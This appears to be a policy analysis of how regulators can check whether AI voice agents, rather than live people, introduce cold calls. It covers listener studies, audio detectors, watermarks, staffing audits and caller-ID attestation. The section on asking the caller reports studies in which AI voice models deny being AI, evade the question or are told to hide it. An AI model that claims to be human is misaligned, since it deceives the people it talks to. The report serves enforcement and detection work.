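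The evidence on timing is less neutral. *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) is a press release from AI Rudder, which sells AI calling. Its chief executive, Teng Ren, describes an agent that stops mid-sentence when a restaurant host says "mm-hmm", then talks over the host, who realizes it is an AI and hangs up. Ren was advertising a product meant to prevent this, so his story illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

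More systematic tests also show that voice agents struggle with conversation. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 278 tasks that required them to follow a policy over several turns. A text model completed 85%, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. An agent can fail a task and still sound human, but a resident who has to repeat an answer three times may begin to suspect that the caller is an AI.

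Newer systems also tend to ignore how people say things, according to *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, a post on the linguistics site Language Log about the paper *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026). In one example, a 911 caller cried but insisted that everything was fine, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. When asked directly, the systems could mostly recognize that a speaker was distressed, but they didn't act on it during the conversation.

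These faults matter less during the introduction than later in the call. The agent has to state a few facts and ask one question, and most residents will answer with a word or two. The introduction is closer to reading a clip than to the tasks that Ray and colleagues set.

The results for conversation are also going out of date quickly. Li and colleagues collected their judgments by September 2025, ten months before OpenAI released its full-duplex system, GPT-Live. No published study appears to give a pass rate for GPT-Live or its rivals. eCommerceNews US describes a benchmark that compared recent AI voices with human originals, but the benchmark measured which voice listeners preferred, not whether they could tell the two apart. The best systems a company can buy at the end of 2026 would probably exceed the top pass rate of 31%.

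### Noticing on an ordinary call

*Hello, It's Me* (2021) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people notice a synthetic voice. Two researchers interviewed 14 computer science students over Zoom with the cameras off. One interviewer spoke normally, and the other played synthetic clips of their own voice. The students thought the study was about speech recognition and privacy. All 14 answered the questions in the clips, opened a website as requested and gave their student ID numbers.

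Only four of the 14 interviewees said afterwards that the voice had seemed "off". The interviewers had told the other ten that their colleague was feeling unwell, and they accepted that excuse. A cold caller could just as easily blame a bad line.

No one who noticed objected. One student said that commenting on the voice would have been "quite the insult!" Another gave the other interviewer's "obviously human presence" as a reason for saying nothing. California and Minnesota both allow an employee to introduce an AI conversation, and the employee's voice may likewise make the resident less likely to question the voice that follows.

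The experiment was small, and the students trusted an invitation from their own department, while a cold caller starts without that trust. But synthetic voices were much worse in 2021 than they are now. It's hard to know which difference matters more.

The same researchers asked 200 people whether the same person was speaking in pairs of recordings. When a stranger's real voice was paired with an imitation of it, half of the answers were correct. For Donald Trump's and Michelle Obama's voices, 80% were correct. A resident has never heard a cold caller before, so they are in the same position as the participants judging a stranger's voice.

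Only one of the survey's two versions mentioned fake speech, and people who got that version were more suspicious of the imitations. Clip and conversation tests nearly always warn people about fake speech, so they probably overstate how many would notice an AI on an ordinary call.

Field reports support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In March 2026, Matt Cortland used an AI agent called Rachel to call more than 3,000 Irish pubs and ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Fortune (2026) reports that Cortland made the voice with ElevenLabs and gave it a Northern Irish accent. According to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), more than 1,000 pubs gave a price and "only a handful" seemed to realize that Rachel was AI.

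However, nobody measured whether the pub staff suspected a machine. Someone who suspected one but answered anyway would look the same as someone who suspected nothing, and some of those who hung up may have known a machine was calling. Asking the price of a pint is also among the easiest conversations an agent could have. A sales call gives the other person more reason to be wary and more time to hear something odd.

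ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call about property sales to an ABC Radio host in Brisbane, Australia. The caller, "Daniel", did not say at the start that it was an AI, and the host took several minutes to realize it. An introduction of the kind California requires would have ended long before the host noticed.

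Cases like this become public because somebody noticed the AI. People who never notice have no story to tell on the radio, so these stories can show what gives an AI away but not how often people notice.

Some agents in use are still easy to recognize. Kim (2026), in *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that isn't a person phoned our company"), reports on a Korean recruiter who took a call from a job applicant's AI assistant. The assistant introduced itself as AI, so the recruiter did not have to work it out. But a commenter on the story described similar calls that sounded like a recording from the start, with replies that did not follow from what the person had just said.

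The evidence is most limited for older people, the group enforcers often worry about most. Lavan and colleagues recruited nobody over 65, and only 3% of the 200 people in the survey for *Hello, It's Me* were 60 or older. Li and colleagues found that younger participants did better than older ones. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but their published comparison stops at 49. Hearing loss could also affect how well people tell the voices apart, and none of these studies would have detected that.

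Experience with technology doesn't reliably help either. In Li and colleagues' test, judges who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those who knew it least. But in the scam-call study, people who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programs misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips, barely fewer than the overall average of 10.

### People who notice may still comply

Recognizing an AI voice does not necessarily protect a resident from a scam. In a survey experiment, 4,100 US adults each received one recording or transcript, made with one of six AI voice models or a human voice. Most were scams, such as a plea from a relative in trouble. Across the AI scams, 16.5% of people said they would do what the caller asked or were unsure whether they would. For a cloned voice of a sister in distress, the figure was 36.1%.

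How persuasive people found the caller best predicted compliance, whether they thought the caller was a human or an AI. Compliance here means what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do on a real call. People also tended to find human-like callers more persuasive, so sounding human may indirectly increase compliance.

The finding would make it harder for Minnesota to defend its rule as protection against deceptive AI, because a company could argue that people comply with a persuasive caller either way. It does not affect the state's argument about the number of calls.

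Participants in this experiment also often mistook real people for AI. They labeled 54% to 76% of human voices as AI, depending on the scenario. They labeled the most convincing AI voice, from a company called Sesame, as AI 66% of the time, which is about as often as they did for real people, so they weren't telling the two apart.

### What a resident's judgment is worth as evidence

A test can measure how strongly a human-sounding voice indicates that the speaker is human by dividing the share of human voices that listeners accept as human by the share of AI voices they accept as human. A result of 1 means that listeners accept both equally often, so sounding human is no evidence that the speaker is human.

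| Test | AI voices accepted as human | Human voices accepted as human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and humans only | 58% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed experiment | 70% | 72% | 1.0 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices | 38.7% | 64.1% | 1.7 |
| Müller and Choong, all AI voices | 28.8% | 64.1% | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, best system | 31% | 70% to 87% | 2.3 to 2.8 |
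| Li and colleagues, worst system | 7% | 70% to 87% | 10 to 12 |

With a ratio of 2, the chance that a flagged caller is AI still depends on what share of all callers are AI. Suppose that one caller in ten is AI and that residents judge callers as well as the players in the web game did. Of 1,000 callers, 100 are AI, and residents flag 71 of them. They also flag 35.9% of the 900 human callers, or 323. Only 71 of the 394 flagged callers, or about 18%, are AI.

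About four out of five sincere reports of an AI caller would be wrong, mainly because so many callers are human. Somewhat better listeners would therefore not solve the problem. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of AI callers.

| Share of callers who are AI | Flagged callers who are AI | Unflagged callers who are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
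| 90% | 95% | 80% |

The last row shows a different danger. If AI takes over most cold calling, residents who suspect that a caller is AI will nearly always be right, but four out of five callers who sound human to them will also be AI.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of cold callers who are AI. The closest measurement is of who answers calls. *FEND* (2026) checked a random sample of 1,000 outbound calls made by a company's voice agents. A human answered 481 of them and an AI assistant answered 69, while nearly all the rest reached voicemail or an answering machine. An AI therefore answered about one in eight of the calls where a conversation was possible. One in ten is plausible for cold callers too, but it is an assumption.

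Several reports about the same company are stronger evidence than one, which gives some support to Minnesota's policy of waiting for three affidavits about political calls. Under the same assumptions, if three randomly chosen residents independently flag the same campaign, the chance that it uses AI rises from 18% to about 46%.

But complainants are a self-selected sample. If a campaign staffed entirely by humans reached 10,000 residents, about 3,600 of them could suspect an AI, and three of those would easily find each other. An investigator would learn more by calling 100 people chosen at random from the campaign's list. About 71 should say they suspected an AI if the campaign used one, compared with about 36 if it used humans.

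Even this fails if listeners all make the same mistake. In Bhatti and colleagues' test, 15 of the 22 listeners labeled one human recording as AI. A real operator with a flat voice and a well-rehearsed script could make nearly everyone who answers suspect an AI.

### How to read a vendor's claim

A company that sells voice agents may advertise them with its own listening test. Suppose the company plays people four recordings, two of them AI, and reports that 81% of listeners took at least one of the AI recordings for human. That 81% includes listeners who were fooled by only one of the two. Many readers would miss this and conclude that the AI fooled four listeners in five each time it spoke, which would be a much stronger result.

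If listeners labeled each recording by tossing a coin, each would have a one-in-four chance of getting both AI recordings right, so 75% would mistake at least one for a human. If they had to pick exactly two recordings as human, only one of the six possible pairs would be correct, so guessing would produce a figure of 83%. The vendor's 81% lies between these two figures.

The result could still be good for the vendor, which wants listeners to do no better than guessing. If listeners labeled each recording separately and their mistakes were independent, 81% implies that each AI recording passed as human about 56% of the time, though that figure would be less impressive in an advertisement.

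Counting listeners who made "at least one" mistake also makes the AI look better as the test gets longer, even if the voices stay the same. If listeners correctly spot 80% of AI recordings, which is better than the players in the web game managed, 36% of them will miss at least one when there are two AI recordings, 67% when there are five, and 89% when there are ten.

A compliance officer should therefore ask the vendor how often each AI recording passed as human, and how often the human recordings did. The figure for human recordings matters because it can vary widely, as it did between 81% and 62% for Lavan and colleagues. The officer should also ask whether listeners could answer "unsure", how the vendor counted those answers, and who selected the recordings, since a good ten-second clip from one call in a thousand is little evidence of how the other 999 sounded.

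The most important question is whether listeners talked to the agent or only heard it. A voice that sounds human in a recording may stop sounding human after two interruptions, and a buyer can't judge whether it will from a claim based on clips.

### A test that would match the rule

A regulator who wants a better answer could pay for a test on ordinary calls. Researchers would recruit a panel of residents, including many people over 65, and tell them to expect some calls over the next few months. Trained employees would give half the panel the introduction that the state requires, and a current voice agent would give the other half the same introduction from the same script.

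After each call, a researcher would first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the caller stood out, and then ask whether the caller was a human or a machine. Answers to the first question show how many people noticed an AI voice unprompted, and answers to the second show how many can identify one when asked. The group with human callers shows how often people wrongly suspect a machine.

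The federal consent requirement means the consent form would have to mention artificial voices, which would hint to participants that a caller might not be a live person. Researchers could weaken the hint by giving both groups the same form, mentioning the voices among other details, and waiting several weeks before the first call.

The test does not need to be large. With 400 answered calls in each group, the margin of error on either group's figure would be at most about five percentage points. If a human answers 48% of calls, as in the *FEND* sample, the researchers would need to place about 830 calls per group.

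## Look for proof of a live person in the call itself

Residents often can't tell by ear whether a caller is human, so an enforcer may look for better evidence in the call. The options, from least effort to most, are to ask whether the caller is human, give the caller a task, run detection software on a recording, or check the recording for a watermark. All of these are ways to find signs of a machine. An admission or a watermark can be strong evidence of AI, but the lack of both doesn't prove that a live person was speaking.

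### Asking the caller

Anyone can ask "Are you a real person?" A "no" is good evidence of AI, because a human has little reason to say it. A "yes" is much weaker evidence of a human, because voice agents often claim to be human or avoid the question.

*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put people's recorded questions to six AI speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about whether to reveal that it was AI. When asked directly, the models admitted to being AI 10% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 22% for models playing a cold caller and 13% for those playing a financial scammer. Across all the graded answers, including those from 17 text models, the models admitted to being AI in 45%, claimed to be human in 35% and were evasive in 20%.

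The researchers then told the three most forthcoming speech models and the three most forthcoming text models never to say they were AI. The models' admission rates fell to between 3% and 27%. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found that six text models given a similar instruction admitted to being AI less than 1.5% of the time. Even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked, admissions stayed below 25% and were often zero.

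A company's agent may also deny being an AI without being told to. Gausen and colleagues found that giving a text model a name, sex and age cut how often it admitted to being an AI from almost 100% to under 50% in most cases. A roofing company that introduces its agent as "Jane" could have the same problem.

Suppose, as before, that one cold caller in ten is AI, and that every human caller truthfully claims to be human. If AI callers admit to being AI 22% of the time, a caller who doesn't admit it to a resident still has an 8% chance of being AI, barely less than the original 10%. If the company has told its AI caller to hide what it is, and it admits this only 3% of the time, the chance is 9.7%.

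An investigator should ask the question in several ways. In the speech tests, the wording and sound of the question explained 37% of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 10%. Repeating the same question helps less, because the models usually gave the same kind of answer each time.

Residents may not ask whether a caller is an AI. *RealityTest* told participants to find out, but only 31% of their responses asked directly. Some asked how the caller had got their number, which is a sensible question, but a voice agent can answer it.

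### What the AI providers require

Several suppliers of the technology prohibit their customers from passing it off as human. Under ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements*, businesses that use its voice agents must tell people, immediately before the conversation, that they are dealing with AI. The suggested spoken notice begins "Hi, I'm an AI assistant." A company that follows this rule cannot present the agent as a live operator.

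Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, prohibits fake personas meant to convince people that they are talking to a human. It requires consumer-facing agents to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. It also prohibits large-scale automated calls to voters that hide that they are artificial. Inworld AI, another provider, requires clear and prominent disclosure.

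OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation but don't explicitly require users to disclose AI. Yet *Text to speech*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says the usage policies require a clear disclosure that the voice is not human. Its guide to custom voices also instructs developers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. The usage policies prohibit political campaigning, so a campaign would need another supplier or special permission to make AI calls to voters.

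A resident can't enforce these terms, because they are part of a contract between the provider and its customer. The usual penalty is losing access to the service. But a company that accepted the terms would find it hard to argue that nobody had told it to disclose the AI.

### Setting the caller a task

Researchers have proposed testing callers with a challenge, a task that a person can do easily but current voice software does badly. For example, the resident might ask the caller to hum a tune. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) explains that the request is meant to distort the fake voice enough for software, or even the listener, to notice. A separate check confirms that the caller performed the task and didn't stay silent.

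An app could run the test for the resident. *DF-Captcha* (2022) describes a call-screening app that plays a recorded request to a suspicious caller and checks the response for anomalies. The app would choose a task to suit the call quality and the caller's apparent surroundings. Human salespeople might also have to take the test if their calls seemed suspicious.

The reported results are encouraging but don't directly apply to voice agents. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* reports that challenges significantly improved existing detectors against five real-time voice-cloning systems. *PITCH* (2024) tested about twice as many kinds of task as the nine in an earlier audio study, and 100 times as many fake recordings. In a real-time cloning attack, a human performs the task and software changes their voice. With a voice agent, the software itself must understand the request and produce the right sound. Voice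 agents could therefore be easier or harder to catch, and a regulator would need new tests to find out.

Challenges also go out of date because they rely on tasks that AI currently does badly. OpenAI already says developers can ask its speech software to whisper, use accents and do impressions. A regulator who wrote particular tasks into a rule might have to replace them with every new generation of voice models.

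The test could be unfair to people with disabilities. A caller who stutters, or whose speech is slurred after a stroke, might sound abnormal to software trained on fluent speakers. A caller with hearing loss might misunderstand the request. A person who types replies for a computer to read aloud would fail any test for a synthetic voice. If companies used such tests to prove compliance, they would have a reason not to hire these people for telephone work.

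Neither California nor Minnesota requires a caller to perform a task, and a busy employee might reasonably refuse, so an enforcer should treat a failure or refusal only as a reason to ask more questions. The method suits investigators who answer calls on test lines better than it suits residents, who can protect themselves faster by hanging up.

### What audio detectors measure

A detector is software that uses patterns in the sound to estimate whether speech is synthetic. Its developers train it on examples of human and AI speech, or choose measurements that differ between the two. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) screened 36 such measurements. The ones that best separated human from synthetic speech after compression all described the first formant, the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract.

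The detector gives each recording a score and flags the call if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the user. A lower threshold catches more AI voices but wrongly flags more humans. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector is as likely to miss an AI voice as to flag a human one. At an equal error rate of 5%, it misses 5% of AI voices and flags 5% of human voices. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

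Synthetic speech is harder to detect over the telephone. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it loses any clues above 4,000 hertz. Compression removes more detail to save bandwidth. Internet calls travel in packets, and phone software may fill the gap left by a missing packet with sound it generates. Background noise can hide clues or resemble the faults a detector looks for. Resemble AI's *Introducing Telephony Optimized Deepfake Detection Model* (2025) cites compression, packets and limited bandwidth as reasons why detection on calls is notoriously difficult. The company sells a detector that it says overcomes these problems.

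A detector trained on the faults of older voice generators may also miss speech from a new one that has different faults. The table shows how far error rates can rise when conditions change.

| Detector and recordings | Equal error rate before added compression | Equal error rate with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 measurements | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, four measurements | 17.0% | 22.9% |
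| Baseline neural detector, laboratory recordings | 0.34% | 7.97% |
| Baseline neural detector, real-world recordings | 8.28% | 25.13% |

The last two rows come from *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The same detector made about 24 times as many errors on real-world recordings as in the laboratory, even before the researchers compressed the audio further. The compressed figures are for a very low data rate. At twice that rate, the error on real-world recordings was 10.94%, so a call's audio quality makes a large difference. The tests used general audio formats rather than telephone calls, but Sukhdeve and colleagues got a similar result of about 23% on a test set that covers telephone transmission.

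Developers can train a detector on compressed speech, but this may create new mistakes. In the same study, one form of training appeared to make detectors associate compression with fake speech, which could lead them to flag real people on poor lines. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of compression mainly made detectors mistake human speech for fake, while another mainly made them miss fakes. An enforcer therefore needs both error rates for the type of line in question, because a single average can hide many false accusations.

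Detecting a synthetic voice is also slightly different from determining whether a person is present, which is the legal question. The British avatar calls used recordings of real actors, so a perfect detector would have classified those voices as human although nobody was speaking live. A detector might also flag an employee's voice as synthetic if their company uses software to soften their accent.

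### A million calls

Suppose a regulator runs a detector on a million calls, of which 2% use AI. The detector misses 5% of the AI calls and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 19,000 of the 20,000 AI calls and 49,000 of the 980,000 human calls, so only 28% of the 68,000 flagged calls use AI.

| Error rate on both AI and human calls | AI calls flagged | Human calls flagged | Flagged calls that use AI |
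|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| 25% | 15,000 | 245,000 | 6% |

With a 25% error rate, close to the worst real-world figure above, about 16 out of 17 flags would be wrong. If 10% of calls were AI calls, 68% of the flags from the detector with a 5% error rate would be correct, compared with 18% for the human listeners in the previous section.

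The regulator can choose a stricter threshold than the one where the two error rates are equal. Suppose a stricter setting catches half of the AI calls but flags one human call in 1,000. It would produce 10,000 correct flags and 980 false ones, so 91% of the flags would be correct. The regulator would miss more violations but accuse far fewer innocent companies. Before buying a detector, it should ask what share of AI calls the product catches on telephone audio when the rate of false flags is very low.

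A flag from the 5% detector raises the chance that a call used AI from 2% to 28%. That is enough to justify opening an inquiry if the inquiry takes little effort and doesn't harm the company, such as a request for call records. Investigating 68,000 calls one by one would be a waste, so the regulator should group them by company and start with the companies that have the highest share of flagged calls.

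A sample of calls from one company can be informative even though the detector is unreliable on any single call. Suppose the regulator has 200 recordings of introductions from the roofing company. At a 5% error rate, the detector should flag about 10 if employees spoke in all of them and about 190 if an AI agent did. Even at a 25% error rate, the expected numbers would be 50 and 150.

As with human listeners, this works only if the mistakes are largely independent. One employee's unusual voice, a bad headset, or a bad phone line could cause the same mistake 200 times. The regulator should record known employees over the same equipment and telephone route, run the detector on those recordings, and compare the results.

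One flag isn't enough to support a penalty. In an ordinary civil case, the state has to show that a violation was more likely than not, and a 28% chance is well below that. The standard is much higher in a criminal case. A high share of flags across many calls could support other evidence, but the company could reasonably ask how the detector performed on the company's phone lines and on the voice generator it allegedly used. If the state can't answer, it should use the result to look for witnesses and records rather than as its main proof.

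Detection during a live call is harder still, because the software must decide within seconds. Gausen and colleagues call this an open challenge because of limits on delay and computing cost. For now, detectors are more useful to an investigator with recordings than to a resident deciding whether to stay on the line.

### Checking for a watermark

An audio watermark is an inaudible pattern that a voice generator adds to its own speech. Matching software can later search a recording for that pattern. A match is much stronger evidence of AI than a detector's guess from the general sound of the voice. But speech has a watermark only if the generator's developer decided to add one.

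More developers now watermark AI-generated audio. OpenAI and ElevenLabs use SynthID, a watermark from Google. OpenAI began adding it to supported GPT-Live audio on July 31, 2026, including audio that businesses generate through its developer service. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a gradual introduction, first for free users and some paid features, with other products due to follow in July. Nothing ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 has the watermark, so its absence from a 2025 call would not help an enforcer determine whether the caller was a live person.

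A resident or investigator who recorded the call can check it afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that users can upload a clip and ask whether Google's AI created it. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a similar service for OpenAI's audio. If that service finds no mark, the speech could still have come from another company's AI or an older OpenAI model, or compression could have weakened the mark. OpenAI advises users not to treat such a result as proof of human speech, and recommends human review when the stakes are high.

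A match also doesn't identify who placed the call, and OpenAI tells users not to infer an account or individual from it. In California, a match may not indicate a violation, because a company may lawfully play a recording in an AI voice after a human introduces it, so the investigator should extract the introduction and check it separately. OpenAI's service accepts up to 60 seconds of audio, which is enough for most introductions.

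The investigator should also find out how a detection tool reached its result. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* first looks for a hidden watermark. If it finds none, a classifier estimates from the sound whether ElevenLabs generated the speech. A court should give a positive result from the classifier less weight than one based on a watermark.

### Whether a watermark survives the telephone

The evidence on whether watermarks survive telephone lines is incomplete, and some of it comes from competitors. ElevenLabs says its SynthID watermarks survive common alterations such as compression, clipping and speed changes. Resemble AI's *The Sovereign Frontline* argues that standard telephone compression strips out most watermarks, then promotes the company's own as an exception. No independent test of SynthID on ordinary phone calls appears to be public.

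Research on other watermarks suggests that whether a watermark survives compression depends on its design. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compared several after repeated compression. Software still found one new watermark in 89.3% of recordings, but it found an established one in only 11.2% and another in none. Even when it detected the new watermark, it often couldn't read the hidden message, which an enforcer might need to identify the source of the voice.

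Developers can make a watermark more robust by training it for the conditions it will face. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that the kind of compression used in training strongly affected how well a watermark survived other kinds. However, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* tested four methods and found that AI-based compression remained the hardest condition, even for methods trained to withstand it.

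A regulator could test fairly cheaply how often checking tools find the marks after a phone call. It could generate several hundred introductions with each major provider's voice agent, play them over ordinary mobile and landline calls, record them at the other end, and count how many marks the tools find. It should run recordings of human callers through the same process to measure false matches. Without those figures, a lawyer can't tell a court how much a match or its absence means.

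*CallShield* (2026) shows that engineers can design a watermark specifically for live calls. The watermark carries one bit every 40 milliseconds in audio of traditional telephone quality, with a total delay of less than 200 milliseconds. That is 25 bits a second, or 500 during a 20-second introduction, before allowing for errors on the line. CallShield uses the watermark to authenticate the caller, so a resident could check that a call came from the roofing company. But the company could add the same watermark to calls from its voice agent, so the resident would still not know whether a person was speaking.

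## Look for proof of a live person outside the call

Investigators can rarely tell from the sound of a call whether a person was speaking. But a company has to pay live operators and schedule their shifts, so its records can show that it had too few of them to introduce its calls. Investigators can use telephone companies' records to find the company. Digital credentials can show that a real person is behind an AI agent, but not that the person spoke on the call. Counting staff is the most useful of these methods for enforcers today.

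### The staffing audit

Suppose the Fresno roofing company's dialing log shows that people answered 30,000 calls in one day and heard its recording on each. Its shift log shows that ten operators each spent seven hours on the telephone that day. If each operator could give at most 120 introductions an hour, together they could have introduced 10 × 120 × 7 = 8,400 calls. At least 21,600 calls, or 72%, therefore had no live introduction. The company would have needed 36 operators to introduce all 30,000.

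A rate of 120 calls an hour allows 30 seconds for each call, with 20 to speak and ten to hear the answer and connect to the next resident. The company may say that its operators work faster, so the investigator should repeat the calculation with shorter times.

| Time per call | Introductions per operator per hour | Calls ten operators can cover | Calls without a live introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
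| 30 seconds | 120 | 8,400 | 21,600 |
| 20 seconds | 180 | 12,600 | 17,400 |
| 15 seconds | 240 | 16,800 | 13,200 |
| 8.4 seconds | 429 | 30,000 | 0 |

To introduce every call, each operator would have had to start a new one every 8.4 seconds for seven hours without a break. In California, the operator would have to give every required disclosure and ask for consent in that time. An investigator could time a reading of the company's own script to show that nobody can do this.

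The audit does not show what replaced the missing operators. The machine may have played the recording without any introduction, or a voice agent may have given one. Minnesota may not need to know which happened, since neither involves a live operator. The difference matters more in California, because the meaning of "natural voice" is unsettled there.

The investigator should remove from the total any calls to people who agreed in advance to receive the message, because neither state requires an introduction for them. If the company can prove prior consent for 21,600 of the people it called, the shortage disappears. The investigator should also remove calls that the statute exempts and calls on which the resident hung up before any message began.

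Telephone records often count a call as answered when voicemail picks up, so a log of 30,000 "answered" calls may include many that no person answered. The shortage remains if people answered more than 8,400 of them, or 28%. In Minnesota, leaving a message on voicemail without prior consent would be a different violation.

Daily totals can also hide a shortage. Suppose people answered only 8,000 calls that day, within the operators' capacity, but 3,000 of those calls came between 6 and 7 p.m. Ten operators could have introduced 1,200 calls in that hour, so at least 1,800 had no live introduction. An investigator should compare staff and calls hour by hour, or over shorter periods if the logs are detailed enough.

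The audit can prove a violation, but a company that passes may still have broken the rule. For example, a company with 36 operators on the payroll might have assigned half of them to answer customers' questions while an AI made the introductions. To check, the investigator could choose 100 calls at random and ask the company which employee introduced each one. The company's records should show that the employee was at work, connected to that call and not introducing another at the same moment.

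The method works best against large campaigns. If the roofing company makes only 500 calls a day and employs one operator, that operator could have introduced them all in a little over four hours, so only evidence about individual calls would show whether the operator did.

### What each record proves

An investigator should collect records from several sources, because a company that wants to hide its voice agent can alter its own logs more easily than a supplier's invoices.

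| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | How many people the company paid, and for how many hours | What work they did; whether a contractor supplied others |
| Shift logs | How many operators were available at a given time | Whether they were speaking to residents |
| Dialing logs | How many calls the system placed and when, and perhaps which operator joined each | Who or what spoke |
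| Telephone company's records | That calls took place, and how long they lasted | Whether a person or voicemail answered, and who spoke |
| Voice-agent invoices | That the company paid for AI speech, and roughly how much | Which calls used it, unless the supplier kept detailed logs |
| Recordings and transcripts | What the speaker said | Whether a human was speaking, unless the file comes from the AI system itself |

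Invoices can support the staffing audit if the billed minutes match the missing calls. At 20 seconds each, introductions for the missing 21,600 calls would take 7,200 minutes. If the voice-agent provider billed the roofing company for about 7,200 minutes that day, its agent probably introduced those calls. The company might reply that the agent was answering customers who phoned in, but records of incoming calls would show whether there were enough to account for those minutes.

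The lack of an invoice proves much less, because a company can run a voice agent on its own computers or hire a marketing firm that pays for the technology. Contractors can also make a lawful campaign look understaffed. If an outside call center supplied 26 operators, they would not appear on the roofing company's payroll. The investigator should therefore ask who supplied labor to the campaign as well as whom the company employed.

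### How caller-ID attestation works

None of this helps until the investigator knows whose records to request, and the number on the resident's screen may be false. Callers can make a telephone display someone else's number, a practice called spoofing. US telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to detect it. Based on the description in the FCC's *Eighth Report and Order* (2024), a call from the roofing company would go through four steps:

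1. The company's telephone provider receives the call and decides how much it knows about the customer and the number.
2. The provider puts its own identity, the calling number and an attestation level of A, B or C into a block of data, and signs the block with a private digital key.
3. The signed data travels with the call through any other telephone companies on the route.
4. The resident's provider uses a matching public key to check the signature, and can use the result when it decides whether to block or label the call.

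To sign calls, a provider must qualify for a digital certificate under rules set by the system's Governance Authority. A valid signature therefore shows which provider vouched for the call and that nobody altered the data on the way, but the provider could still be wrong about the call.

| Level | What the provider claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, full | It originated the call, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's connection with the number | The roofing company uses a number its provider assigned to it |
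| B, partial | It originated the call and knows the customer, but has not verified the connection with the number | The company uses a number from a different provider |
| C, gateway | It brought the call into its network but has no relationship with the caller | The call arrives from a foreign telephone company |

All three levels concern the customer and the number, so an AI-voiced call can correctly carry an A-level attestation. In *STIR/SHAKEN for Voice AI Agents*, Mogul advises businesses that want this level to use numbers from the provider that carries their calls and to complete that provider's identity checks. The guide comes from Telnyx, a telephone company that also sells voice agents. If the roofing company followed this advice as a Telnyx customer, Telnyx could truthfully give its agent's calls the highest level.

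Some telephones may display "Verified" when such a call arrives. A resident could easily think this means someone has verified the person speaking, when the provider has checked only the business and its number. Conversely, a call started by a real person may receive a poor attestation. The May 2026 proposal discussed below records a concern from Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, that its users' calls may receive C-level attestations and be blocked or marked as spam.

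### How reliable the attestations are

Providers also give the A level to calls that don't qualify for it. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on May 20 to tighten the attestation rules, reports that Lingo Telecom gave the A level to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls. Lingo had relied on its customer's claim to have a right to the numbers. The notice also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and health care providers. More than half had an A- or B-level attestation.

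A call's attestation level is still some indication of whether the call is unwanted. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. But the ten providers with the highest share of robocalls gave the A level to 71% of the calls they signed. TransNexus sells call authentication software, and its figures come from its customers' networks, so they may not match the country as a whole.

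In the same data, only 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the resident's provider, and 33.8% had an A-level attestation. The system works only on internet-based telephone networks, and older equipment along the route can remove the signature. An enforcer therefore can't treat a missing attestation as a sign that the caller was hiding something.

The May proposal would add the three levels to the FCC's own rules and specify what a provider must do before using each one. This would make the attestations a better guide to who is calling, but they still wouldn't show whether the voice is a live person's, because a provider could follow the stricter rules perfectly and give an AI's call the A level.

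### Tracing a call to its source

Investigators can use a traceback to find the source of an unsigned or spoofed call. In the procedure described in ConnexCS's *What Is a Traceback?*, the provider that delivered the call to the resident identifies the company that handed it over. That company does the same, and so on back to the provider that first put the call on the network. The companies in between don't need to know who placed the call.

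A rule in the Federal Register requires US providers to answer a traceback request within 24 hours. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), the telephone industry's tracing body, reported 3,606 tracebacks of suspected unlawful robocalls in 2024, averaging 4.9 steps between companies. It identified 714 providers, 275 of them for the first time. In 69% of completed tracebacks, the provider warned the caller or cut off its service, down from 84% the year before.

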